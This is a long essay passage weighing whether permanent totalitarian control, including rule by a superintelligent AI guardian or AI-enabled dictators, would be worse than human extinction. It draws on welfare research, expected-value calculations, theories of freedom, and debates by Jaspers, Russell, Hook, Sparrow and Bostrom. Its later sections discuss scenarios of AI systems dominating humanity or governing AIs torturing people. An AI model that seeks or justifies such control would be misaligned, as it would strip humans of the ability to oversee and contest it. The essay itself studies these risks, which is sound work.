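A life can be much worse than a free one and still be worth living. A controlled world would be worse than extinction only if a great many lives in it were worse than no life, or if enough were terrible to outweigh all the tolerable ones. The evidence from harsh regimes mostly concerns lives that are worse than free ones.

The German Socio-Economic Panel first interviewed East Germans in June 1990. Their average life satisfaction was around 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a little over 7 in West Germany. The dictatorship had already fallen, so hope may have raised their answers. Still, these don't look like the answers of people who had just left lives worse than not existing.

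Afghanistan is a much worse case. For the *World Happiness Report 2025*, interviewers asked people to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Afghans living under the Taliban gave an average of about 1.4, the lowest of any country, while Finns gave 7.7. Hunger and the loss of foreign aid explain some of Afghanistan's low score, so the score doesn't measure the effect of repression alone.

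The ladder also doesn't show the point at which life is no better than being dead. In a small British pilot study, Tessa Peasgood and colleagues found that people put that point at about 2 out of 10. People in Ghana and Kenya put it below 1 when the research organisation IDinsight asked them. The average Afghan life is worse than none by the British figure but better than none by the African one, and Afghans themselves might put the point somewhere else.

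Health economists measure the difference more directly by asking people how many years of life they would give up to avoid an illness. A year in full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0. In a 1993 British survey of about 3,000 adults, a year of extreme anxiety or depression with no other problem scored about 0.41. A year of extreme pain and extreme anxiety for someone who could not leave bed, wash or do anything else scored −0.59, which is worse than being dead. This suggests that fear alone, the main experience of most people in a police state, usually leaves a life worth living, while constant severe pain may not. But most respondents were imagining the illnesses, and patients tend to rate their own lives higher than outsiders do.

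People can adapt to extreme captivity. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 people whose answers they used, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Nearly half of those contacted did not reply, and unhappy people may have been less likely to respond. These patients also had families and nurses trying to make their lives better, whereas a political prisoner's guards may be trying to make the prisoner's life worse.

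Evidence from the camps is hard to interpret. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, wrote that suicide was rare there, though later researchers have disputed this. Even if he was right, prisoners may have gone on living for their families' sake or in the hope of release, without finding any value in their days. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn wrote that he blessed prison for what it had taught him, but then imagined the dead replying that this was easy for him to say, since he had survived.

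Hope matters particularly here because a permanent regime would take it away. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, another camp survivor, recalled that deaths in his camp rose sharply between Christmas 1944 and New Year. The camp's doctor thought that many prisoners had expected to be home by Christmas and had lost heart. This is only one doctor's explanation, and winter and hunger were also killing prisoners. But if it is even partly right, the ratings of people who expect their regime to fall overstate how good life would be under a permanent one.

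A regime's total welfare could be negative even while most of its subjects still preferred to be alive, because it might treat a minority far worse than the rest. Suppose that life outside its camps is poor but just worthwhile, at +0.3 units a year, while a year in a camp is worth −20. Total welfare falls below zero once about 1.5% of the population is in the camps. Around 1950, Soviet camps and prison colonies held some 2.5 million people, or about 1.4% of the population. The welfare figures are invented, so this comparison cannot establish whether Stalin's Soviet Union contained more bad than good.

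Technology could raise or lower welfare under totalitarian rule. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan suggests that drugs or genetic engineering might create a population that wants to do what its government asks, so that totalitarian rulers could get their way without extreme brutality. People in such a world might rate their lives highly, but their loss of freedom could still be a disaster even if they did not suffer.

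### What a chance of recovery is worth

A regime that could never end would be worse than extinction if the world under it contained even slightly more bad than good. In practice, nobody could know that a regime was permanent, so any comparison with extinction has to give some weight to the chance of recovery.

Let $N$ be the number of subjects, $w$ how far below zero a year of each one's life falls, $T$ the length of the regime in years, and $R$ the value of everything that would follow if humanity became free. If $p$ is the chance of recovery and extinction counts as zero, the controlled world is better than extinction when

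$$pR > NwT, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{NwT}{R}.$$

Ten billion people at minus one unit a year for 1,000 years make −10<sup>13</sup>. Suppose recovery would bring 10<sup>15</sup>, which is what the same number of people would have at plus one unit a year for 100,000 years. The controlled world then beats extinction if the chance of recovery is more than 1%. A longer regime or worse lives raise this threshold:

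| Length of regime | Welfare per person per year | Total before recovery | Chance of recovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | −1 | −10<sup>12</sup> | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | −1 | −10<sup>13</sup> | 1% |
| 1,000 years | −10 | −10<sup>14</sup> | 10% |
| 10,000 years | −1 | −10<sup>14</sup> | 10% |
| 10,000 years | −10 | −10<sup>15</sup> | 100% |
| 100,000 years | −10 | −10<sup>16</sup> | No chance is enough |

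The thresholds depend just as much on how good the recovered future would be. If all of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives lasted 80 years at plus one unit a year, recovery would be worth 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> units. A 1,000-year regime at minus one unit would then be better than extinction if the chance of recovery was more than one in 80,000. For a 100,000-year regime at minus ten units, the chance would have to be more than 1.25%. Someone who expects a vast and happy future should therefore accept a great deal of tyranny to keep recovery possible.

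Human extinction would be less final if another intelligent species evolved afterwards. If there were a 5% chance that one would evolve and build a future as good as the one humanity lost, the threshold in the basic example would rise from 1% to 6%.

So far the calculation has treated the length of the regime and the chance of recovery as separate numbers, but both depend on how secure the regime is. Suppose it has a constant chance $h$ each year of giving way to freedom. It will last $1/h$ years on average, and freedom will come eventually. With ten billion subjects at minus one unit a year and a recovery worth 10<sup>15</sup>, the controlled world is better than extinction when

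$$\frac{10^{10}}{h} < 10^{15},$$

which means a yearly chance of more than one in 100,000. The Soviet Union's risk of collapse was about 1.4% a year, more than a thousand times that. A world tyranny no more secure than past ones would therefore be much better than extinction on these figures, unless its subjects' lives were over a thousand times worse. Only a regime of a kind nobody has yet seen could be worse than extinction, so this part of the argument depends on whether permanent control is possible.

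Such a regime might also destroy humanity by mistake. The Global Priorities Project warns that global totalitarianism could worsen other existential risks through bad government. Caplan agrees that frightened officials would be slower to report a looming disaster, though he thinks totalitarian states are in some ways better at dealing with dangers they take seriously. A constant risk of extinction would not change the one-in-100,000 threshold, because it would reduce the expected suffering and the chance of recovery by the same proportion.

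### Whose welfare counts

These sums assume the total view, on which a future's value is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Henry Sidgwick defended this view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), arguing that a population should grow past the point where average happiness is highest, as long as the extra people add more happiness than the others lose. On this view, a dull, obedient world of ten billion people whose lives are barely worth living is better than extinction, and a world of twenty billion such people would be better still.

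On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating more people who would be happy. Almost none of the people who would benefit from a recovery in 1,000 years exist yet. If they never existed, nobody would miss out, so the 10<sup>15</sup> on the other side of the calculation counts for almost nothing.

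Whether future suffering counts depends on the version of the view. Narveson thought that people have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable, but no duty to have one who would be happy. If miserable future people count in this way, a controlled world full of them is worse than extinction, whatever might come afterwards. A stricter version counts only the people alive at the start. If they would rather live under the regime than die, the regime is better than extinction, even if all their descendants are in agony. Most people find this hard to accept, which is a good reason to prefer Narveson's version, though its defenders still have to explain why future misery counts and future happiness doesn't.

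Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) defends the view that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness. If suffering counts a hundred times as much as an equal amount of happiness, the 1% threshold in the basic example becomes 100%. If no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, no chance of recovery can justify the regime.

The stronger version implies that even a long free future might be worse than extinction, because it would also include some people in extreme pain from accidents, disease or cruelty. Most people would reject that conclusion. Anyone who thinks a mostly happy free world is better than an empty one has to accept that happiness can outweigh at least some extreme suffering, though they can still give suffering extra weight.

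*Beyond Existential Risk* shows how a common intuition can lead to a similar conclusion. It describes a utopia of a hundred billion free, happy people. Many people think that making this world ten times larger would make it far less than ten times better, as if goodness had an upper limit. The paper then describes an "infernotopia", in which huge numbers of beings throughout the solar system live long lives of excruciating pain. Making that world ten times larger does seem to make it about ten times worse.

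To bring out this second intuition, the paper imagines a choice between letting the infernotopia happen and using a risky technology. The technology will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the infernotopia ten times larger. If the larger one is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10%, apparently by mistake.)

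The paper estimates that about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, anyone who assigns even slightly more than a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance to a future that devotes all of them to suffering must conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. The paper treats this as a problem for the idea that goodness is limited, which seems better than accepting the conclusion. Otherwise, a guess about the tiny probability of the worst possible ruler would settle every question about the future.

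### Why a ruler would keep people suffering

A secure ruler might have little reason to keep his subjects miserable. Slave-owners and dictators have made people suffer largely to get work and obedience out of them. If machines did the work and prevented rebellion, the ruler would have no use for human subjects. He could ignore them, let them starve or kill them, but killing everyone would be extinction, not a worse fate. The Khmer Rouge told people from the cities that keeping them was no gain and losing them was no loss. The regime starved many of them and worked them to death.

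Farm animals are the usual counterexample. People don't want chickens to suffer, but the cheapest way of producing meat makes them suffer on an enormous scale. Yet the comparison also supports the objection, because the main reason to keep the animals would disappear if factories could grow meat more cheaply without them. Similarly, an AI that had a use for human labour would probably soon find a better substitute.

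A rich ruler might even be kind, since it would cost him very little. If robots produced a thousand times as much as people do today, he could give everyone a comfortable home and keep nearly all the output for himself.

The best reply is that some rulers enjoy cruelty. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators contributed to some of history's greatest catastrophes. They fear that such people could cause suffering on a far larger scale with advanced AI or brain emulation. They also argue that malevolent people often rise to power, which would make them more common among rulers than in the general population.

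80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* lists the traits in this argument as narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to coldly manipulate people) and sadism. A ruler whose machines had made his subjects useless would treat them differently depending on which trait he had. A purely Machiavellian ruler would see them as an expense. A psychopath might not care whether they lived or died. A narcissist might keep them to admire him, and would want them to look happy. Of the four traits, only sadism would make their suffering a goal in itself.

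There is some evidence that real dictators have enjoyed other people's suffering. Alexander Orlov, a Soviet secret police officer who defected, wrote that Stalin laughed helplessly while the head of his bodyguard acted out how Grigory Zinoviev, an old colleague of Stalin's, had begged for his life before being executed. The story is second-hand, and enjoying an enemy's humiliation doesn't imply wanting billions of strangers to suffer forever.

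But even a few sadists among secure rulers could matter. Suppose 99 in 100 rulers would keep their subjects mildly content, at +0.1 units of wellbeing a year, and one in 100 would keep them at −10. If the populations and durations were equal, the harm done by the one sadist would slightly outweigh the good done by the other 99. The figures are arbitrary, but they show why someone could think a permanent dictatorship worse than extinction on average while expecting most dictators to be fairly harmless.

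Punishment is another motive. A ruler with perfect machines would not need to frighten the public, but he might still want to frighten rivals or take revenge on people who had opposed him. He would have a limited number of enemies, but if he uploaded them, death would no longer limit each one's sentence. A million prisoners at −100 units a year for a million years would make −10<sup>14</sup>, ten times the total for ten billion people in the basic example. So a regime could contain more bad than good even if it left nearly everyone in peace.

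Ideology can make rulers cruel even when cruelty does not serve their interests. In November 1943 the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners at labour camps around Lublin, many of whom had been making goods for the German war effort. Ideology led to killing in that case, but a doctrine that sinners must suffer, or that pain purifies people, could lead a ruler to keep victims alive to suffer.

*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests taking ideology seriously in a very rich world, because people's desire for comforts levels off as they get richer, while their desire to advance a cause may not. A ruler with the resources of a galaxy might therefore spend nearly all of them on his ideals. In the paper's example, he builds endless temples to his favourite god. If he also believed that the god wanted worshippers and that their devotion had to be painful, the number of victims could grow with the number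 of temples.

Digital labour could cause suffering without any cruelty. If the cheapest way to run a factory or a research laboratory involved conscious software, a regime might run trillions of minds without asking how they felt. This would resemble the farming case, but with far more minds. The regime would have some reason to keep them content, since miserable workers often work badly. It might also save money by using software that wasn't conscious, if that software could do the same work. The danger is greatest if suffering is hard to separate from useful work, and nobody yet knows whether it is.

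These replies show that a ruler with capable machines might keep people or other minds suffering, but not that he probably would. Except for the reply about digital labour, each depends on the ruler wanting more than security and wealth.

### Futures between worthless and best

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill objects to sorting futures into two groups, near-worthless and near-best. This division supports Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. If all catastrophes are about equally worthless and all other futures are about equally good, people who want to help future generations need only make catastrophe less likely.

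A permanent dictator is MacAskill's simplest counterexample. The dictator's world could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what he wanted. He wouldn't necessarily become good as he learned more. He might learn what was right and not care, or he might avoid moral arguments because he was afraid they would change his mind.

Defenders of the two-group picture can argue that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to ideal, or that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than nearly any other, so every future without it is worthless by comparison. MacAskill finds no strong evidence for the first claim and is undecided about the second. But even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups might divide space between them. If a quarter of the settled galaxies went to people who used them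 well and the rest to a tyrant, the future would be neither near-best nor near-worthless.

To show what goes wrong, the paper splits the effect of any action $x$ into two parts. Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and $K$ the value of the future if people do avoid it, with a subscript $b$ for what happens if nobody acts. The change in expected value is

$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

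The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe does not happen. In the paper's example, terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce this to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse for ever. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, the sum is

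$$(1.00 - 0.99) \times 1 + 1.00 \times (0.95 - 1) = -0.04.$$

Following maxipok means choosing the world government, even though on these figures its harm (0.05) is five times the benefit of removing the risk (0.01). The harm comes from a permanent loss of freedom too mild to count as a catastrophe.

The formula counts every catastrophe as zero, which leaves out the difference between extinction and a world of torment. If $C$ is the average value of the futures in which catastrophe happens, the full change is

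$$(P_x - P_b)(K_b - C_b) + P_x(K_x - K_b) + (1 - P_x)(C_x - C_b).$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the average catastrophe is worth −2 because some are hellish. Reducing the chance to 9% would gain 0.03. Now suppose a safeguard left the chance at 10% but raised the average to −1, perhaps by making it impossible for governing AI systems to torture anyone. That would gain 0.1. If some tyrannies could be worse than extinction, making the worst ones milder could be worth more than making catastrophe slightly less likely.

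## Worse than extinction: the argument from freedom

Making tyrannies less painful would not be enough if freedom matters most. Some people think a life without freedom lacks what makes human life worth continuing. Permanent control would take freedom from everyone, including everyone born later, so on this view humanity's survival would be worth no more than its extinction, and perhaps less. The argument applies even if nobody suffers, which makes it broader than the argument from suffering, but it depends almost entirely on the claim that human life is not worth continuing without freedom. Philosophers argued over that claim most fully in the 1950s, when the choice seemed to be between nuclear war and Soviet rule.

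### Jaspers on the bomb and total rule

The Nazis intended to send the German philosopher Karl Jaspers and his Jewish wife to a concentration camp in 1945, but the US Army first captured Heidelberg, where they lived. *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (Andrén, 2019) describes a 1956 radio talk in which Jaspers concluded that humanity would most likely destroy itself with nuclear weapons. He developed the talk into a 1958 book, translated as *The Future of Mankind*.

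Jaspers compared the atomic bomb with totalitarian rule in his book, which a review in Time's *Books* (1961) quotes: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living." *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024) explains that Jaspers gave the two dangers equal weight and refused to accept surrender as a way to avoid nuclear war. He thought that people without freedom merely persist as organisms, and that people could risk their own lives, and even all human life, for a life worth living.

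Jaspers gave the two dangers equal weight and did not call either one worse. He also denied that either was certain to be final. According to Time, he thought that one atom bomb might not lead to the use of all the others, and that people driven into totalitarian slavery by fear of the bomb might eventually regain their freedom.

He had come closer to today's argument just after the war. Printculture's *Spoken in 1945* quotes a passage in which he imagines a dictatorship like Hitler's taking over America. The Allies had freed Germany, but if the English-speaking world fell, "there would no longer be an outside" from which anyone could free it. He still did not think slavery could last for ever, but he expected it to last so long that this was little comfort. He also said that no dictatorship could be overthrown from within, but the Romanians overthrew theirs in 1989.

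The political scientist Hans Morgenthau admired *The Future of Mankind* but saw a problem with sacrifice in a nuclear war. As Bousquet recounts, Morgenthau thought people can find meaning in dying for a cause partly because others live on to remember them. A nuclear war might leave no one to do so. Jaspers could reply that refusing to submit is right even if no one survives to honour it. But no one would survive to be free either, so the sacrifice would achieve something only if an unfree life is worse than no life at all.

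### Hook, Russell and permanence

The American philosopher Sidney Hook and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell debated the same choice in the magazine *The New Leader* between April and July 1958. Russell wanted the great powers to negotiate, and The New Republic's *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations* (1958) reports that he had called for a summit and an end to nuclear weapons production, by Britain alone if necessary. But if the Soviet Union refused to disarm, he preferred that the West disarm anyway, even if communist rule followed. *The Quick and the Dead*, an editorial of the time, described his side as arguing for "life" at all costs, through surrender if necessary.

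Hook thought the West should keep its weapons and be prepared to use them. Soviet leaders wanted to survive too, so a West that was ready to fight would probably keep both its freedom and the peace, while one that had promised to surrender would invite threats. In a later article, Hook (1962) asked why resisting communism should be wicked if resisting Hitler had been just. He considered the objection that Hitler's opponents had at least expected the free world to survive, and replied that there was reason to think it could survive this time too.

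Russell answered Hook that tyrannies end but extinction is permanent. Plenty of history supports him. Genghis Khan's armies devastated northern China in the early thirteenth century, but Chinese theatre flourished under his grandson Kublai. The Soviet Union dissolved 33 years after the exchange in *The New Leader*, so if the West had destroyed humanity in 1958 to escape Soviet rule, it would have been escaping a state with only a few decades left. Hook could have replied that the Soviet Union might have lasted much longer if it had conquered all the freer countries, for the reasons Caplan gives.

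Unlike Hook's argument, the newer one assumes that the tyranny would be permanent. If nobody could ever recover from it, extinction would no longer be worse merely because it is final, and Russell's reply does not settle which of the two final states is worse. But anyone who uses the newer argument has to show that a regime could last for ever, which Hook never needed to do. If the regime has even a small chance of ending, Russell's reply still gives some reason to think extinction is worse.

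### How a life could depend on freedom

People who say that an unfree life is not worth living can mean several things. Let $G$ stand for the other good things in a life, such as pleasure and friendship, and $B$ for the bad things. Let $F$ be the person's freedom, from 0 for none to 1 for complete freedom, and let $a$ and $d$ be positive numbers that say how much it matters:

| How freedom matters | Value of a life | Value with no freedom |
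|---|---|---|
| It is one good thing among others | $G + aF - B$ | $G - B$ |
| Other good things count only as far as the person is free | $FG - B$ | $-B$ |
| Lacking it is a harm in itself | $G - B - d(1-F)$ | $G - B - d$ |

The most common view is that freedom is one good thing among others. On this view, losing freedom makes a life worse, but the life is still worth living if its other good things outweigh the bad ones. This view therefore does not support the argument that permanent total control would be worse than extinction.

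Jaspers's words fit the second view best. On that view, an unfree person's pleasures and friendships count for nothing, while every pain still counts. This implies that a contented subject whose only misfortune was one toothache would have been better off never existing, which is very hard to believe. Someone could avoid this by saying that the pains count for nothing too, but then a slave under torture would be no worse off than a comfortable one.

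On the third view, survival is worse than extinction only if $d$, the harm of being unfree, outweighs all the good that remains in the average life. The best way to test whether it does is to imagine people who have lost their freedom but little else.

### Three kinds of regime

Philosophers usually explain welfare as pleasure without pain, as getting what one wants, or as having things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge and friendship. The table applies these accounts and the accounts of freedom given at the start of this report to a cruel regime, a regime that keeps its population content, and a kind AI guardian that monitors everyone and almost never interferes.

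| Account | Cruel regime | Contented population | Kind guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom as non-interference | Unfree | Unfree, as other ways of life are closed | Almost entirely free |
| Freedom as non-domination | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Freedom of thought | Mostly lost to fear | Lost | Kept, if the AI leaves thoughts alone |
| Welfare as pleasure | Often worse than no life | Very good | Good |
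| Welfare as getting what one wants | Often worse than no life | Good, unless implanted wants don't count | Good, except for those who want self-government |
| Welfare as a list of goods | Often worse than no life | Poor, but perhaps worth living | Good, but self-government is missing |

The cruel regime is a poor test of the argument from freedom, because suffering alone might make life under it worse than no life at all. The contented population and the kind guardian are better tests, because in both cases people lack freedom without suffering.

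### A contented population

In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows people in bottles, trains them in their sleep to like their place in society, and gives them a pleasant drug called soma. Nearly everyone is cheerful. The state sends the few who want something else to live together on islands. John, who grew up on a reservation outside this society, tells one of its rulers that he claims the right to be unhappy, and later hangs himself. The novel is unusually fair to the ruler's side, because hardly anyone born inside the system shares John's horror.

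These people are unfree on every account in the table. They also lack positive liberty, or control over oneself, which Berlin contrasted with non-interference. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that supporters of positive liberty fear a person's own desires may rule him as a master rules a slave. In Huxley's world the rulers have chosen people's desires, so even those who do exactly as they like are carrying out the rulers' plan.

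But if welfare is pleasure, a world of soma is better than most people's lives today, and much better than extinction. If welfare is getting what one wants, the comparison depends on whether wants that a ruler implanted count. Excluding them all seems too strict, since every child gets many wants from parents and schools. A more plausible rule would exclude wants that people would give up if they understood how they had acquired them, but Huxley's rulers prevent people from finding out which wants those are.

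The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just feel as if they do. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 77% leant towards refusing and 13% towards accepting.

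People can prefer a real life to Nozick's machine without preferring death to the machine. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", which is close to a premise the argument from freedom depends on. But if a daughter were already inside, happy, and no one could ever get her out, very few mothers would switch the machine off and let her die. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard also found that people's refusal to plug in partly reflects attachment to the life they already have. When he asked students to imagine they had been in such a machine all along, about half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to stay.

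Huxley's people have more than Nozick's, because their colleagues exist and their work keeps a real society going. Of the items on a list of goods, they lack knowledge of their situation, deep attachments and any say in how they live, and their pleasures are shallow. This is a terrible waste of what people could be. It still seems wrong to say that they would be better off dead, and they would certainly say no if asked.

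### A kind guardian

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people under a kind AI guardian would be its pets, even though it would leave them their own minds. On Pettit's account, power over people dominates them unless they can effectively contest it. Governments can meet this condition because citizens can overthrow them as a last resort, but nobody could overthrow an AI far more intelligent than humanity. Even an AI that asked people what they wanted and did it would dominate them, because it would be free to stop.

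Sparrow also considers an AI that will never want to harm people. He thinks people would still not be free, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, and he doubts that anybody could build such limits into a superintelligence. He also cites Pettit's test of freedom, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who knew that they survived only because a machine allowed it might spend much of their time trying to please it, as dogs do with their owners. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) likewise concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions.

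Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would make it bad for God to exist. A perfectly good God would be even harder to overthrow than an AI, yet many people hope one exists. Luck also imagines a humanity so corrupted by luxury that it decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to allow the attacks. Luck thinks an AI that could stop them would be better, even though it would dominate people. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons.

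Luck supports this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents have to dominate their children to some degree, because without this power children would lose care and intimacy. He accepts that the comparison is weaker for adults, who do not need care in the same way and would never outgrow the guardian's control. He is also not confident that a friendly AI would be the right sort of guardian. The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that any group of rulers could have the knowledge and virtue that guardianship demands. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, but people would find its virtue hard to check and could do nothing if they misjudged it.

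Sparrow has a strong case that living under such a guardian would mean a real loss of freedom, but neither he nor Luck argues that it would be worse than extinction. Sparrow proposes halting research that might produce a superintelligence, which would be a much smaller loss than everybody's life. A dog with a kind owner has a life worth living even though it is not free, and putting it down for its lack of freedom would not benefit it.

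If domination alone made life worthless, most human lives so far would have been worthless too. Serfs lived at the mercy of their lords, and for centuries English law gave husbands extensive power over their wives' property and persons. Someone could answer that these lives led to freer ones, which permanent guardianship would not. But then the loss is humanity's control over its own future, rather than anything missing from each person's life. That loss may be very great, but it would have to outweigh billions of good lives in every generation to make extinction preferable.

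### What unfree people have thought of their lives

The simplest objection to the argument is that enslaved people have found their lives worth living. In 1835 Harriet Jacobs, an enslaved woman in North Carolina, hid from her owner in a space under her grandmother's roof that was too low to stand in. She stayed there for nearly seven years, watching her children through a hole she had bored in the wall, before she escaped to the North. Freedom from her owner mattered so much that she gave up light, movement and company for it. Yet she wanted to live, and her children were a large part of the reason.

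Frederick Douglass's testimony supports the argument better. He escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, and wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) that as a boy he had often wished himself dead. He had no doubt that he would have killed himself, or done something that got him killed, "but for the hope of being free". A permanent regime would take away that hope. But Douglass had been reading about liberty and knew that some Black Americans were free, whereas people born centuries into a permanent regime might never have had such a hope in the first place.

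People living under permanent control would probably adapt their preferences to it. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this kind of adaptation to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If people stopped wanting freedom, its absence would no longer frustrate them, but their loss could still be great.

A survey cited by the economist Amartya Sen suggests a good reply to this. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, nearly half of the widowers surveyed near Calcutta described their health as bad or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. The widows had apparently learned to expect very little. Someone who has adapted to tyranny may similarly say that all is well because she has never been able to imagine anything better.

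The reply shows that contented subjects may be much worse off than they say, but it gives no reason to think they would be better off dead. Free people have adapted too, and may overrate what they are used to. The fairest test would be to let people try both ways of life and then choose. Defectors from North Korea have come close to doing this, and most do not go back, though some have. This is good evidence that freedom makes life better, but hardly anyone concludes from it that the relatives they left behind have lives not worth living.

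Love and thought have also survived under tyranny, and can be as real there as in a free country. The Russian poet Anna Akhmatova composed much of *Requiem*, about the families of Stalin's prisoners, when it was too dangerous to keep on paper. She wrote down lines for a friend to memorise, then burned the paper.

A defender of the argument can answer that Akhmatova needed a room where nobody could see the paper. Cheap cameras might have caught her, and a device that read thoughts could have done so without the paper. So the objection is strong against the claim that every unfree life is worthless, but weaker when applied to a regime that controls minds as well as behaviour. Even under such a regime, a mother could love her child unless the ruler had some reason to prevent it.

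### Choosing death for everybody

People who admire the choice of death over slavery usually have in mind someone choosing for themselves. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Jewish rebels besieged by the Romans at Masada decided to die rather than become slaves. He says the men killed their wives and children before dying themselves, leaving 960 dead, and that two women and five children survived by hiding. Modern historians doubt parts of his account. Still, the women who hid would plainly have objected to anyone making that choice for them.

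*On Absolute Morality*, a contribution to a 1950s American debate on nuclear weapons, says that if people ever had to choose between surrender and death, "not only for ourselves but possibly for the whole human race", a morality that approved of choosing death would be a curious one.

Hook's side could reply that surrender also decides for everybody, since it commits unborn generations to a tyranny they never chose. This is true, but under most tyrannies someone who finds life unbearable can still refuse to go on living, while nobody can reverse extinction for those who would have preferred to live. The difference disappears only if the ruler can stop people from dying, as the operator of an uploaded mind could.

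The objection is harder to make on behalf of future people. On a person-affecting view, extinction does not wrong them, because they will never exist. But everyone alive at the time would die, and the many who would rather live under the tyranny have the clearest objection to extinction.

### From value to permissible risk

Three claims are easy to confuse: that permanent control would be very bad, that it would be worse than extinction, and that people would be justified in risking extinction to avoid it. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third, partly because whether a risk is justified also depends on how likely each outcome is.

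Let a free future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let permanent control be worth $-v$. Suppose an action lowers the chance of permanent control by $c$ and raises the chance of extinction by $e$. The change in expected value is

$$c(1+v) - e.$$

Suppose permanent control is worse than extinction, with a value of −0.5 on a scale where extinction is 0 and a free future is 1. A war that made permanent control two percentage points less likely but extinction five points more likely would still be a bad bet, because it would change the expected value by 0.02 × 1.5 − 0.05, or −0.02.

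The third claim doesn't depend on the second either, because the odds matter as much as the ranking of the two outcomes. Suppose life under permanent control would be tolerable, at +0.2, and therefore better than extinction. An action that made it two percentage points less likely but raised extinction risk by one would still increase expected value by 0.02 × 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.006.

If permanent control were much worse than extinction, the formula would give even quite dangerous actions a positive expected value. At −10, the war in the first example would have an expected gain of 0.17. But a positive expected value does not settle whether anyone may take the risk. A doctor who is sure that a patient's remaining life will be worse than death still may not kill him without his consent. A government that gambled with extinction would be putting billions of people, most of them citizens of other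 countries, at risk without their consent.

The government might also misjudge the danger. It could not know that the tyranny would be permanent, and its ministers would have a personal reason to exaggerate, since a conqueror would be more likely to kill them than to kill ordinary citizens. If the government surrendered and the regime proved temporary, later generations might still recover. If it chose extinction because it wrongly believed the regime would be permanent, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

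Hook's argument about deterrence avoids some of these problems. If being ready to fight makes both war and conquest less likely, then $c$ is positive and $e$ is negative, and the policy is worth having whether or not tyranny is worse than extinction. But the threat has to be credible, so somebody must be prepared to carry it out. If the threat failed to deter an attack, a retaliation that destroyed humanity would benefit no one unless life under the conqueror was worse than no life, and even then it would kill people without asking them.

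## Surveillance meant to prevent catastrophe, and limits on it

People could bring about permanent control while trying to prevent extinction. A government that feared a homemade plague would have a defensible reason to watch everybody, and frightened voters might support it. Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that the world might need such surveillance. His critics reply that the surveillance could be the greater danger.

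### An urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. If it did, it could not uninvent the technology.

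Bostrom's main example is a hypothetical world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the hypothetical world, governments could not confiscate all the glass and metal, and they could not keep the method secret, because other physicists would work it out. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would destroy many cities.

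The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

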